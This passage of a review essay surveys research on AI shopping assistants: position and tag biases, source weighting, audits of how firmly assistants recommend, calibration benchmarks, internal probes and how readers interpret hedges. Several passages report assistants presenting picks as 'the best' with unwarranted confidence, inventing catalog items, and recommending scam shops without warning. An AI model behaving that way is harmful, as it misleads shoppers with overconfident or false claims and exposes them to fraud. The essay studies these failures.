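An assistant's choice can depend on a product's position as well as its qualities. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop page with eight products in two rows and randomly varied their positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts. Their estimates imply that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as the same product in the bottom row. The ratio was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling a model to ignore position made no significant difference,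 and the position effect persisted when the model received a plain ranked list of data instead of a page.

The models also avoided products tagged "Sponsored", which protects shoppers from advertising. They favoured products marked "Overall Pick", which passes on the shop's endorsement without any information about how the shop chose them. In a further experiment, an AI agent used data on competitors' sales to rewrite one seller's product description. A single rewrite significantly raised the product's share in a quarter of the tests, although the product itself was unchanged.

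Allouah and colleagues also found that a model update can change these preferences. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top one, and sales shifted substantially between products. A shopper who asked before and after the update could have received different recommendations based on the same evidence.

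*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024) tested how models respond to contradictory web pages, using real pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. A page's relevance to the question affected the models far more than stylistic features such as scientific references. The success of Chu and Hou's invented trial is compatible with this finding, because the trial was highly relevant to whether the product worked. It was also the only difference between two otherwise identical listings.

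Favoring the most relevant text causes problems when evidence is thin. If a shopper asks whether Vacuum A is good on pet hair, the most relevant text on the web is probably the page where the manufacturer answers in those words. A laboratory comparison of forty vacuums might mention Vacuum A once, in a table of dust measurements, without using the phrase "pet hair".

Models weigh information partly by its source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave thirteen open-weight models pairs of tables that disagreed about one fact concerning a fictional person, product or place. They attributed each table to a source and measured how the probability of each answer shifted. The models generally favoured government agencies, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

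But when a less credible source's claim was repeated, the models could come to favour it over the more credible source's claim. This is the mistake in the earlier example of five web pages that copied one press release about A's runtime. It looks fixable, because Schuster and colleagues used additional training to reduce the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the models' original preferences between sources.

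The tables gave no good reason to believe one version over the other, and the models could choose "Can't be answered", but most rarely did. OLMo-2 32B gave that option an average probability of 0.2%. When the tables had no named sources, Qwen2.5 32B gave it the highest probability, 59%, but naming the sources lowered this to 46%. A definite answer from these models therefore didn't mean that the evidence had settled the matter, though they are small by current standards and larger ones may abstain more readily.

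### How firmly assistants present a pick

In their September 2026 audit, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues put 117 questions to the three consumer services and to OpenAI's and Google's APIs. They analysed wording only in the consumer services' answers, 700 of which recommended at least one product or brand.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
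| Labels a product "best", overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap of products between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |

ChatGPT would probably tell the shopper "my pick is Vacuum A", while Gemini would be more likely to list A among several options. Better evidence can't plausibly explain a gap as large as 79% to 7%, because both systems answered the same everyday questions from the same public web, even though they displayed mostly different sources. The "best" labels are somewhat weaker than they look, because they include labels like "best budget option" as well as overall winners.

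An assistant can call a product the best and still admit that the evidence is poor, so it would help to know how often the answers did so. The coding instructions in the audit's appendix include a yes-or-no question about explicit disclaimers on confidence, but the paper doesn't report the share of answers that had one. The category is also so broad, covering "that depends", advice to consult a professional, an admission that the assistant could verify only a few products, and a warning that prices may have changed, that even a high share could consist mostly of remarks about prices.

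Each overlap figure is the number of products named in both of two answers to the same question, divided by the number named in either. If two answers each listed ten products, an overlap of 0.178 would mean that they shared about three. Gemini's figure would mean between four and five shared products, and the figure for AI Overviews about six. ChatGPT's answers differed from each other about as much as they differed from Google's AI Overviews. The true overlaps are somewhat higher, because the count treats "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products.

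### What a changing pick reveals

Suppose the shopper asks for the best cordless vacuum ten times, and the assistant names A four times, B three times and C three times, calling each one the best. Only one vacuum can be the best, so at most four of the ten answers are right. If "the best" conveys 90% confidence, the assistant is overconfident on this question by at least 50 percentage points. We can conclude this without testing the vacuums, as long as the question means the same thing each time.

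Picking the same product every time is only weak support for a firm claim, though varying picks are a reason to doubt one. An assistant that names A all ten times could be wrong all ten times, since consistency can come from habit. Chu and Hou's models chose the known brand in all 670 trials when the listings gave them only a name.

The audit's overlap figures can't be used for this calculation because they cover all the products in an answer, not just the first. An assistant could keep the same first pick every time and change only the alternatives. Different search results could also justify a different pick.

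An assistant that changes its pick from one day to the next may not harm the shopper much either. If the reviews of products A and B amount to a near tie, the assistant can acceptably pick A on Monday and B on Tuesday, as long as it doesn't present either as the clear winner. Instability is more worrying when it affects facts, such as A's weight, which stays the same.

Assistants seem to contradict each other on facts. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a test by Product.ai, a start-up that checks product claims. The company asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity the same 220 shopping questions five times each and found a repeatable factual conflict on 86% of the questions. If "repeatable" means that each service kept giving its own answer, a shopper who asked one assistant again would get the same answer and might take that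 as confirmation.

### Qualifying phrases in real conversations

*ChatGPT Can't Sell* (Tannenbaum, 2026) estimates how often assistants express doubt by counting cautious phrases in the first replies of English conversations with older GPT models, held from 2023 to 2025. In 279 conversations where the user seemed to want a purchase recommendation, 109 first replies (39%) contained a phrase such as "however", "it depends" or "keep in mind". Some of these users wanted films or books, so Tannenbaum also looked separately at 56 conversations in which the user clearly meant to buy something. In those, 57% of first replies contained such a phrase (95% interval 43% to 70%).

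The figure for a more recent model, GPT-5.4, was 31%. This doesn't show that assistants have become less cautious, because the recent answers came from prompts a company used to monitor how brands appear in AI answers, and the lists of phrases differed between samples. The author's firm also has commercial ties to an AI sales agent, which gives it an interest in portraying general assistants as hesitant sellers.

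A bigger problem is that these phrases often have nothing to do with evidence. "Vacuum A is light. However, its bin is small" counts as qualified, although both statements may be certain. The search would miss "Only six people have reviewed it", which the shopper needs to know. The 279 replies suggest that the phrases are largely a matter of general style. They appeared in 25 of the 63 replies with a recommendation phrase (about 40%) and 84 of the 216 without one (about 39%). They were more common when the user had stated a budget or another requirement (52%, against 35% otherwise), perhaps because requirements create trade-offs to discuss.

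The position of a correction also matters, because a reader who stops early may act on the wrong recommendation. In a small experiment by Tannenbaum with GPT-5-nano, an invented customer needed a venue for seven people. The model first recommended the cheaper venue, which had six seats, and only later in the same response concluded that the customer needed the one with eight.

The company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity about buying from about 151 brands and checked the answers for risky shops, such as sites that impersonate real retailers. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* that these shops appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that included one, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and 34% mentioned it without comment. Only 9% warned the shopper away, even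 though such shops clearly call for caution.

### Published accuracy figures

OpenAI has published one set of accuracy figures for product recommendations. In November 2025 it launched shopping research, a ChatGPT feature that asks clarifying questions, searches for several minutes and then writes a buyer's guide. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) says that the feature uses a version of GPT-5 mini with extra training on shopping tasks, and that OpenAI tested it on difficult requests with many requirements. The Decoder's *OpenAI turns ChatGPT into a shopping agent that researches and compares products* reports accuracy of 64% for shopping research, 56% for GPT-5-Thinking, 52% for GPT-5-Thinking-mini and 37% for ordinary ChatGPT Search.

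These percentages measure what OpenAI calls product accuracy, the share of products in an answer that meet the user's stated requirements, such as price, colour, material and specifications. Even with the specialized feature, about a third of the products failed at least one requirement. The requests were deliberately hard, so the failure rate for simpler ones is probably lower. OpenAI has released several stronger models since, but when it announced better product comparisons in March 2026, it claimed more speed, relevance and coverage without giving a new accuracy figure.

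Product accuracy also leaves out performance and ranking. Suppose a shopper asks for a cordless vacuum under a certain price and weight, and both A and B qualify. An answer listing both would score 100% in either order, even if it called A "the best cordless vacuum for a small flat" based on six reviews.

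## Whether a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy

An assistant that calls Vacuum A the best might still contain some internal sign that the choice is uncertain. To look for that sign, researchers usually ask the model to rate its confidence as a number, read the probabilities it assigns to words, or repeat the question and count how often the answers agree.

### Asking, reading and repeating

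Asking a model how confident it is works with any chatbot and can target a particular claim, such as whether vacuum A picks up more cat hair than vacuum B. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, so "90%" may reflect how people usually talk about confidence more than any information about the vacuums. The number can still be informative. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to elementary mathematics problems, and the figures stayed reasonably calibrated on types of problem that weren't in the training data.

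A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the prompt allows only the answers "A" and "B" and the model gives "A" a probability of 0.8, a researcher can treat 0.8 as its confidence in A. But a token probability measures how well a token fits the text so far. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", which is false even though each word follows naturally from the last. "Superb on pet hair" is just as natural after the name of a vacuum, whether or not it is true of that vacuum.

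Token probabilities are also hard to interpret when a model reasons before it answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that has already written "therefore the answer should be C" will give "C" a very high probability on the next line, however weak the reasoning was. Many companies also don't release these probabilities.

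Repeating the question works because models choose their words partly at random. If an assistant picks A in seven of ten runs, its confidence in A is 0.7 by this method. Xiong and colleagues also tried adding a misleading hint to the question ("I think the answer might be ..."), on the theory that a confident model would keep its answer. Agreement can also be weighted by the confidence stated in each run. If three runs give A at 90%, A at 80% and B at 70%, agreement alone puts confidence in A at 2/3, and weighting puts it at 170/240, or about 0.71.

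Agreement measures how consistently a model gives the same answer, regardless of the evidence behind it. If an assistant answers ten times that vacuum A runs for 60 minutes because every page it found copied the manufacturer's press release, the agreement score is 1.0, even though only the manufacturer has timed the battery. The score would fall if the sources disagreed, so a heavily advertised vacuum could score higher than one that several laboratories have tested with mixed results.

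A model's confidence can be a poor guide to its accuracy on questions that people often get wrong. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) measured GPT-4's confidence by agreement among ten answers. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.078 on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and 0.445 on TruthfulQA, which consists largely of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. The model probably repeats the misconception because its training text does. Stated confidence had a somewhat lower ECE on both tests, at 0.024 and 0.350 respectively, but the error on TruthfulQA was still large.

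Tian and colleagues found that, for chatbots of that period, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement between repeated answers. Calibration improved further when they asked for several guesses with a probability for each. On science exam questions, asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.201 to 0.056. A shopper could similarly ask for the probability that each of four vacuums is the best, which makes the model more likely to account for the alternatives.

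Xiong and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that most stated confidence figures fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, while accuracy was often much lower. They also measured how often a correct answer received a higher confidence than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. In one comparison, methods that use the model's internal probabilities scored 0.605, and methods that use only its text scored 0.522. Neither type of method would help much in telling a strong product recommendation from a weak one.

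### Newer models on questions with known answers

Those results are from 2023, and the best models have improved a lot since. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, asking each question three times and requesting a probability with every answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, exact calculation, the wording of well-known books, and facts that a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day.

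Each question had four options, so someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103. A human volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. A fairly accurate model can easily do worse than the guesser, since one that is right 80% of the time but always claims certainty scores 0.20.

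Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, which matters for shopping because companies often use smaller, faster models for everyday requests. GPT-5 did better with moderate or high reasoning effort (0.117 and 0.121) than with low effort (0.141). Flash-Lite was poorly calibrated even though it was one of the most recent models in the test.

The kiosk questions are the closest to a shopper's problem, because nobody can look up how well an untested vacuum cleans. Models handled them fairly well. They usually stated about 25% confidence and were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident. But each question had four options, which made 25% the obvious confidence to state for a guess. A shopper who asks for "the best cordless vacuum" gives the model no list of options and no hint that a guess would be acceptable.

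Michael and colleagues tested 11 somewhat older models on six sets of questions, after publishing their plan for the study. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But this average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect.

The LifeEval test measures whether a model's stated confidence tracks its accuracy as a task gets harder or easier. The model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the correct probability for any guess. Changing the range makes the task harder or easier without changing anything else, and even a perfect answer is usually uncertain. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models stated an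 average probability of 34.2%, when the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, when the true figure was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues attribute this to confidence being noisy and varying less with difficulty than accuracy does. If the same holds for shopping, an assistant will tend to be underconfident about a vacuum's weight, which it can copy from a page, and overconfident about which of two similar vacuums cleans better. The second question is very hard. The reviews of A and B supported a confidence near 50%, which a model that rarely goes below 80% is unlikely to state.

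Models that reason before answering did much better on LifeEval than ordinary chat models. The correlation between their stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the chat models, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037 instead of 0.150. The chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of their answers, compared with 61% for the reasoning models. But life expectancy has excellent public statistics, and some models may have seen the tables in training, while no such table exists for cordless vacuums.

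### Internal signals of accuracy

When a model's stated confidence is wrong, the model either lacks better information or fails to use it. Miao and Ungar (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*. They studied three small open-weight models (models whose internal values anyone can download): Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

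Each layer of a model represents the text being processed as a long list of numbers, called activations. Miao and Ungar had the models answer each question 50 times to see how often they got it right. They then fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations, to predict that success rate. In one layer of the Qwen model, the probe's output correlated at 0.80 with actual accuracy, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked.

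The weights of each probe define a direction in the space of activations, and the cosine of the angle between the two directions measures how similar the probes are. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In every layer of the Qwen model, it stayed below 0.04. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would also be almost at right angles, so the result means roughly that the signal for "likely to be right" and the signal for "will claim to be right" are nearly unrelated.

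The directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned in later layers (cosine up to 0.26) when the prompt requested only a confidence rating, but pointed in opposing directions (cosine as low as −0.63) when it requested a rating and a solution together. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", a slightly odd name because the joint prompt put the rating before the solution. The result is also hard to reconcile with LifeEval, where models that reasoned first were much better calibrated. The difference may come from the models, since those with 7 or 8 billion parameters get little training in judging their own reasoning.

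Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy signal to correct the stated figure. They found a confidence direction by subtracting the model's average activations for low confidence ratings from those for high ones. In a technique called steering, adding a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model writes raises its stated confidence, and subtracting it lowers that confidence. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average stated confidence was 65% without steering, 23% under strong negative steering, and 99% under strong positive steering.

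The full method first uses the probe to estimate how likely the model is to solve the question, then applies the amount of steering that should make the model state that probability. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

The probe would be difficult to apply to vacuums. Fitting it requires many questions with known answers, and using it requires access to the model's activations, which outside testers of ChatGPT or Gemini don't have. Miao and Ungar tested only small models on questions with checkable answers. A more basic problem is that a model may contain information about whether it can solve an equation, but if nobody has measured how well vacuum A cleans, it may contain no information about whether its answer is accurate.

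### Whether hedges follow confidence

Assistants rarely give shoppers a percentage. They are more likely to hedge with words like "probably" or "I think". People disagree about what these words mean, but a model's hedges could still be informative if it used them on its own consistent scale, with "probably" always marking more confidence than "possibly".

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether hedges reliably reflect internal confidence in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each sentence a model wrote, they sampled more answers to the same question and used the share that didn't contradict the sentence as the model's internal confidence. They then averaged this confidence over all the sentences that contained a given hedge.

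Within one set of questions, a model's average internal confidence when it used a hedge on some questions predicted its confidence when it used the same hedge on the others fairly well, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16. When Liu and Cohan applied these averages to a different set of questions, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. "Probably" may therefore reflect a different level of confidence in a trivia answer than in an answer about vacuums.

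Different hedges also stood for similar levels of confidence. Most models seemed to keep them in a consistent order across sets of questions, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between the orders was 0.88 when sentences without a hedge counted as a category and 0.27 when they didn't. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. It therefore seems reasonable to give some weight to whether an assistant hedges but very little to which hedge it uses. Larger models were more stable across sets, but they distinguished less between hedges.

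Liu and Cohan measured confidence by agreement, so the problem of repeated claims applies to their results. Even a model that passed their test perfectly could present a manufacturer's claim as fact.

Hedges might instead convey how much evidence there is. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested this separately from likelihood, using the same Beta curves as the earlier calculation with reviews. They gave each of nine models 100 numbers drawn from a curve and asked for two phrases. The first described how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and the second described how certain the estimate was, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain". The scenarios included floods, cancer and restaurant recommendations.

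The certainty of the estimate depended on the sum of the curve's two parameters, which works like a count of reviews. The sum is 16 for Vacuum A's curve, Beta(14,2), and 210 for Vacuum B's, Beta(188,22). A good model should use more certain phrases as the sum rises. The score, from 0 to 1, measured how often the model's phrases came in the right order, with a deduction for phrases it never used.

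GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty, and no model scored above 0.40 for certainty. The models mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of sample size. Giving them the sample size directly didn't help, so they seem to have trouble choosing the words, not doing the statistics. Part of the low score may be an artifact, since the samples ranged from 50 to 950 and someone could reasonably call estimates from 450 and 950 cases equally certain. When Cerda-Mardini and colleagues scored the phrases by the spread of the curve instead, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

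That is still far below its score for likelihood. An assistant like this might correctly say that A is "about as likely as not" to be better than B, but describe six reviews and 200 reviews with the same phrase. The models had to choose from fixed lists, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would mention the number of reviews if they could write freely.

### An audit of recommended items

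Unlike these experiments, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) tests a model's confidence in its own product recommendations. It covers the most basic claim in a recommendation, that the item exists in the catalog it is supposed to come from. Ravikumar works for Amazon but did the study independently.

The audit covered Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B and Claude Sonnet 4.6. For each catalog, each model received the 30 most recent choices of each of about 300 users, recommended ten items to each user and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The catalogs were MovieLens (62,423 films), the Yelp Open Dataset (150,346 local businesses) and Amazon's toys and games (890,874 products). The models had no search tool and no copy of the catalog, so they had to rely on their training.

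| Share of recommended items not in the catalog | Films | Local businesses | Toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 2.0% | 11.6% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.6% | 12.9% | 53.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.7% | 38.7% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.2% | 14.4% | 50.6% |

About half of the suggested toys were not in the catalog. Ravikumar attributes this to web text mentioning well-known films often but rarely naming obscure toys outside shop pages. A cordless vacuum from a small manufacturer is more like an obscure toy than a well-known film in this respect.

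The models' stated confidence barely tracked their accuracy. Across the twelve combinations of model and catalog, the share of recommended items that were actually in the catalog ranged from 39.0% to 99.4%, but mean confidence stayed between 67 and 86. Each model stayed close to its own average across catalogs, about 73 for Claude and 85 for Mistral. As a result, all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, by 24 to 43 points for toys. These errors don't show that a model is generally underconfident or overconfident, because a fixed confidence of 80 is too low when nearly every item is right and too high when half are wrong.

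Within the toy catalog, too, Mistral's confidence stayed essentially the same when fewer of its suggestions were real catalog items. For users whose next choice was a popular toy, 52.1% of its suggestions were real, compared with 28.2% for users whose next choice was an obscure one.

A toy classed as "not in the catalog" may be real but missing from Amazon's data. Deciding whether two product names refer to the same item is also hard. On identical model outputs, common matching programs gave error rates for toys that differed by more than a factor of ten. One popular rule accepts a match if all the listing's words appear in the model's suggestion, so a short listing can match many different suggestions. Ravikumar checked 201 items by hand and chose a language model as the matcher because its overall rate came closest to the human one. It still misjudged about a fifth of the toys, but its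 false matches and missed matches nearly cancelled out. An estimate anchored to the human labels puts the share of toys missing from the catalog at 51%, within a range of about 42% to 61%.

A fair objection is that the prompt asked for confidence in the recommendation in general, so a model could reasonably rate a toy as a good match for a child without considering whether Amazon stocked it. Ravikumar agrees and describes the result as a mismatch between the question and the measure. The problem is the one described earlier, in which a single figure stands for five claims.

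On the Yelp data, a prompt that mentioned the catalog raised the share of real businesses in both models' suggestions, but only Llama's confidence rose too. Llama's share of real businesses rose from 87.1% to 98.5%, and its confidence rose from 75 to 86. Claude's share rose to 91.1%, but its confidence fell from 67 to 53, so its calibration got worse.

### Leaving out low-confidence items

A system can use a confidence figure to abstain, which means declining to answer or recommend when confidence is too low. Conformal abstention sets the threshold using examples with known answers, which in Ravikumar's version were recommendations to 100 other users per catalog. To keep 90% of genuine items, for instance, the procedure finds the confidence level that 90% of the genuine items in these examples reached. The system then withholds any new recommendation below that level.

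A confidence threshold controls how many real items the system keeps, but it lowers the error rate only if false items tend to have lower confidence than real ones. Suppose an assistant suggests 100 toys, of which 50 are real, and the threshold removes 5 of the real ones. If it also removes 25 of the false ones, 45 real and 25 false toys remain, and the error rate drops from 50% to 36%. If confidence is distributed the same way for real and false toys, the threshold removes 5 of each, and the error rate stays at 50%.

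Ravikumar's results were close to the second case. He tried four thresholds for each of the twelve combinations of model and catalog. The largest reduction in the error rate was 1.65 percentage points, the median was 0.02, and in 18 of the 48 cases the remaining items were slightly worse than the full list. A better threshold wouldn't have helped, because the confidence figures contained almost no information about which items were real.

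Ravikumar's audit didn't test commercial assistants with web search or a retailer's product feed. These systems can check whether a vacuum is on sale, so their rate of missing products should be far lower than 50%. Search helps much less with the claim that one vacuum cleans better than another, because there may be no page that settles it. A flat confidence figure would do the most harm for that kind of claim.

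### Confidence for each item and source of doubt

Some researchers calculate confidence from a model's internal values while it ranks products, instead of asking the model. Kweon, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Decomposition for LLM-based Recommendation*, began by showing that such rankings are unstable. They gave small models the same user and 20 candidate items five times, or changed a minor detail such as the order of the candidates. Ranking quality typically varied by about 30% around its average, and still by 10% to 20% after the models had extra training on the task.

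Twenty items have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, too many to sample. Kweon and colleagues instead ask the model which single item the user would like most and read the probability it gives to each candidate. They treat a ranking as a series of such choices, each from the items that remain. If the probabilities are 0.5 for vacuum A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, the chance of the order A, B, C is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2) = 0.3. The overall uncertainty is the entropy of the probabilities of all possible rankings, which is zero if the model always gives the same ranking and grows as the probability spreads out.

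This total can be split into two parts:

total uncertainty = uncertainty due to the prompt + average uncertainty within a prompt

Suppose one wording of the shopper's question gives vacuum A a 90% chance of ranking above vacuum B, and another gives it 10%. The average is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. With either wording alone, the uncertainty is only 0.47 bits, and the other 0.53 bits come from the difference in wording. If both wordings had given A a 50% chance, the total would also be 1 bit, but none of it would come from the wording. A single question can't show whether the model treats the vacuums as a near tie, as in the second case, or strongly favors one because of an irrelevant detail, as in the first.

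Kweon and colleagues tested whether lower uncertainty went with better rankings, counting a ranking as good if the item the user chose next was near the top. For groceries, without extra training, the ranking with lower calculated uncertainty was the better of two 60% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. The ranking with higher stated confidence was better 57% to 64% of the time. With extra training, the ranges rose to 70% to 73% for calculated uncertainty and 66% to 70% for stated confidence. Calculated uncertainty was fairly consistently the better measure, but only slightly. Prompt uncertainty made up a smaller share of the total in larger models and a larger share when the list of candidates was long, which is one reason to compare a few vacuums at a time instead of forty.

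A single confidence figure for a whole list can still mislead. If an assistant is 75% confident in its top ten, the doubt may be about the order of the last few products, which hardly matters, or about which one comes first. *EviRank* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence separately for each position. It combines three signals from inside the model: how much better one item matches the user's history than the next item does, how narrowly the model's attention focuses on parts of the input, and how much its output probability changes from one position to the next. It gives less weight to a signal that is itself uncertain.

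With the Qwen2.5 model, the ranking with the higher EviRank confidence was the better of two 67% of the time for groceries and 71% for video games, compared with 65% and 63% for stated confidence. With Llama 3, stated confidence appeared to be very slightly ahead on both, but this may be a mistake. The Llama 3 figures that Yan and colleagues list for stated confidence are almost identical to those that Kweon and colleagues reported for their own method, and higher than those Kweon and colleagues reported for stated confidence. EviRank took almost ten seconds per list, while an ordinary ranking took about half a second.

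An assistant couldn't show EviRank's scores to a shopper as percentages, because Yan and colleagues state that the scores are not calibrated probabilities. They trained the score at each position towards a fixed discount: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. A score of 0.9 for Vacuum A would mark it as a relatively dependable first pick, but the 0.9 wouldn't be a 90% probability. Both methods also count a ranking as good when it predicts what a person chose next, so a high score for A would mean that the shopper is likely to choose it, even if Vacuum B cleans her carpet better.

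## How readers respond to hedges, numbers and sources

A confidence estimate helps a shopper only if she understands roughly what the assistant meant and acts differently because of it. Researchers have tested both conditions, though more often with medical questions and trivia than with products.

### What "likely" means to a reader

People attach fairly high probabilities to common hedges. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled ratings of 115 expressions from earlier psychological research, an average of 336 per expression. On average, people took "likely" to mean a probability of 0.66 and "very likely" to mean 0.85.

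Duan and colleagues also estimated the level of confidence each of these expressions corresponded to when OpenAI's GPT-4o used it. They told the model to include such expressions in its answers to a science quiz, then gave each expression the value that best predicted whether the answers containing it were right.

| Expression | Average meaning to people | Value fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
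| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The zero for "likely" is probably an artefact. The training set held only 300 questions per quiz, and an expression's fitted value falls towards zero if it appears in just a few answers that all happen to be wrong. But the human meanings also failed in a test that doesn't depend on the fitted values. Duan and colleagues used them to separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on school mathematics problems, and the meanings scored 0.41, where 0.5 is chance. Answers that would have sounded more certain to a person were somewhat less likely to be right.

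Readers can also disagree about how confident the same hedged answer sounds, which averages don't show. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, showed native speakers of seven languages 80 hedged answers per language, written by GPT-5 mini. For each answer, the speakers estimated the lowest and highest probability that the AI seemed to assign to being right. These ranges were 23 percentage points wide on average in English and 29 in Hindi. Some people's ranges for the same answer didn't overlap, even after the researchers removed speakers who failed attention checks.

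Japanese speakers assigned lower probabilities to strong expressions than most other speakers did, and Italian and Hindi speakers assigned higher probabilities to weak ones. Each language had only seven to ten annotators, so a few unusual ones could account for part of these differences. Still, an assistant that translates "almost certainly" word for word may convey a different probability in another language.

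If the shopper's range for "likely" is 23 points wide and centred on 0.66, she could take the word to mean anything from about 0.54 to 0.77. She can learn from it that a product is the favourite, but not whether the chance is 60% or 70%. This may be precise enough for vacuums A and B, because the chance that A has the higher satisfaction rate ranged from 0.09 to 0.53 depending on the prior, and ordinary words can easily separate "very unlikely" from "about even".

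### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that hedges change what people do. They gave 404 US adults eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people couldn't answer from memory. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, adapted from Microsoft Copilot's real answers, and a fourth group had no AI. Everyone could search the web. The AI was right on four of the eight questions.

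In two groups, Kim and colleagues added a hedge to the start of half of the AI's answers, chosen at random. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| What participants saw | Gave the AI's answer | Gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
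| Impersonal hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges made a statistically significant difference. The people without AI did best, which makes sense because the AI got half of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than flipping a coin. Yet people followed its answers 81% of the time when it didn't hedge.

Because the hedges were random, they didn't indicate which answers were right. They helped by making people less willing to follow an unreliable AI, so an assistant that is usually right could mislead people by hedging everything. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the AI got wrong, and lowered it from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the AI got right. If those effects stayed the same, random hedges would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Impersonal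 hedges raised accuracy by 15.2 points on questions the AI got wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points on questions it got right, so on the same assumption they would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time.

The first-person group also seemed more careful with answers that had no hedge. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, they still answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group and 33.0% in the group that never saw a hedge. Reading "I'm not sure" on some questions may make people doubt the AI on others. This would explain most of the advantage of first-person hedges, since the two hedged groups did about equally well on hedged answers (52.0% and 48.0% when the AI was wrong). The breakdown was exploratory, with just over 90 people in each hedged group, so I wouldn't rely on it heavily.

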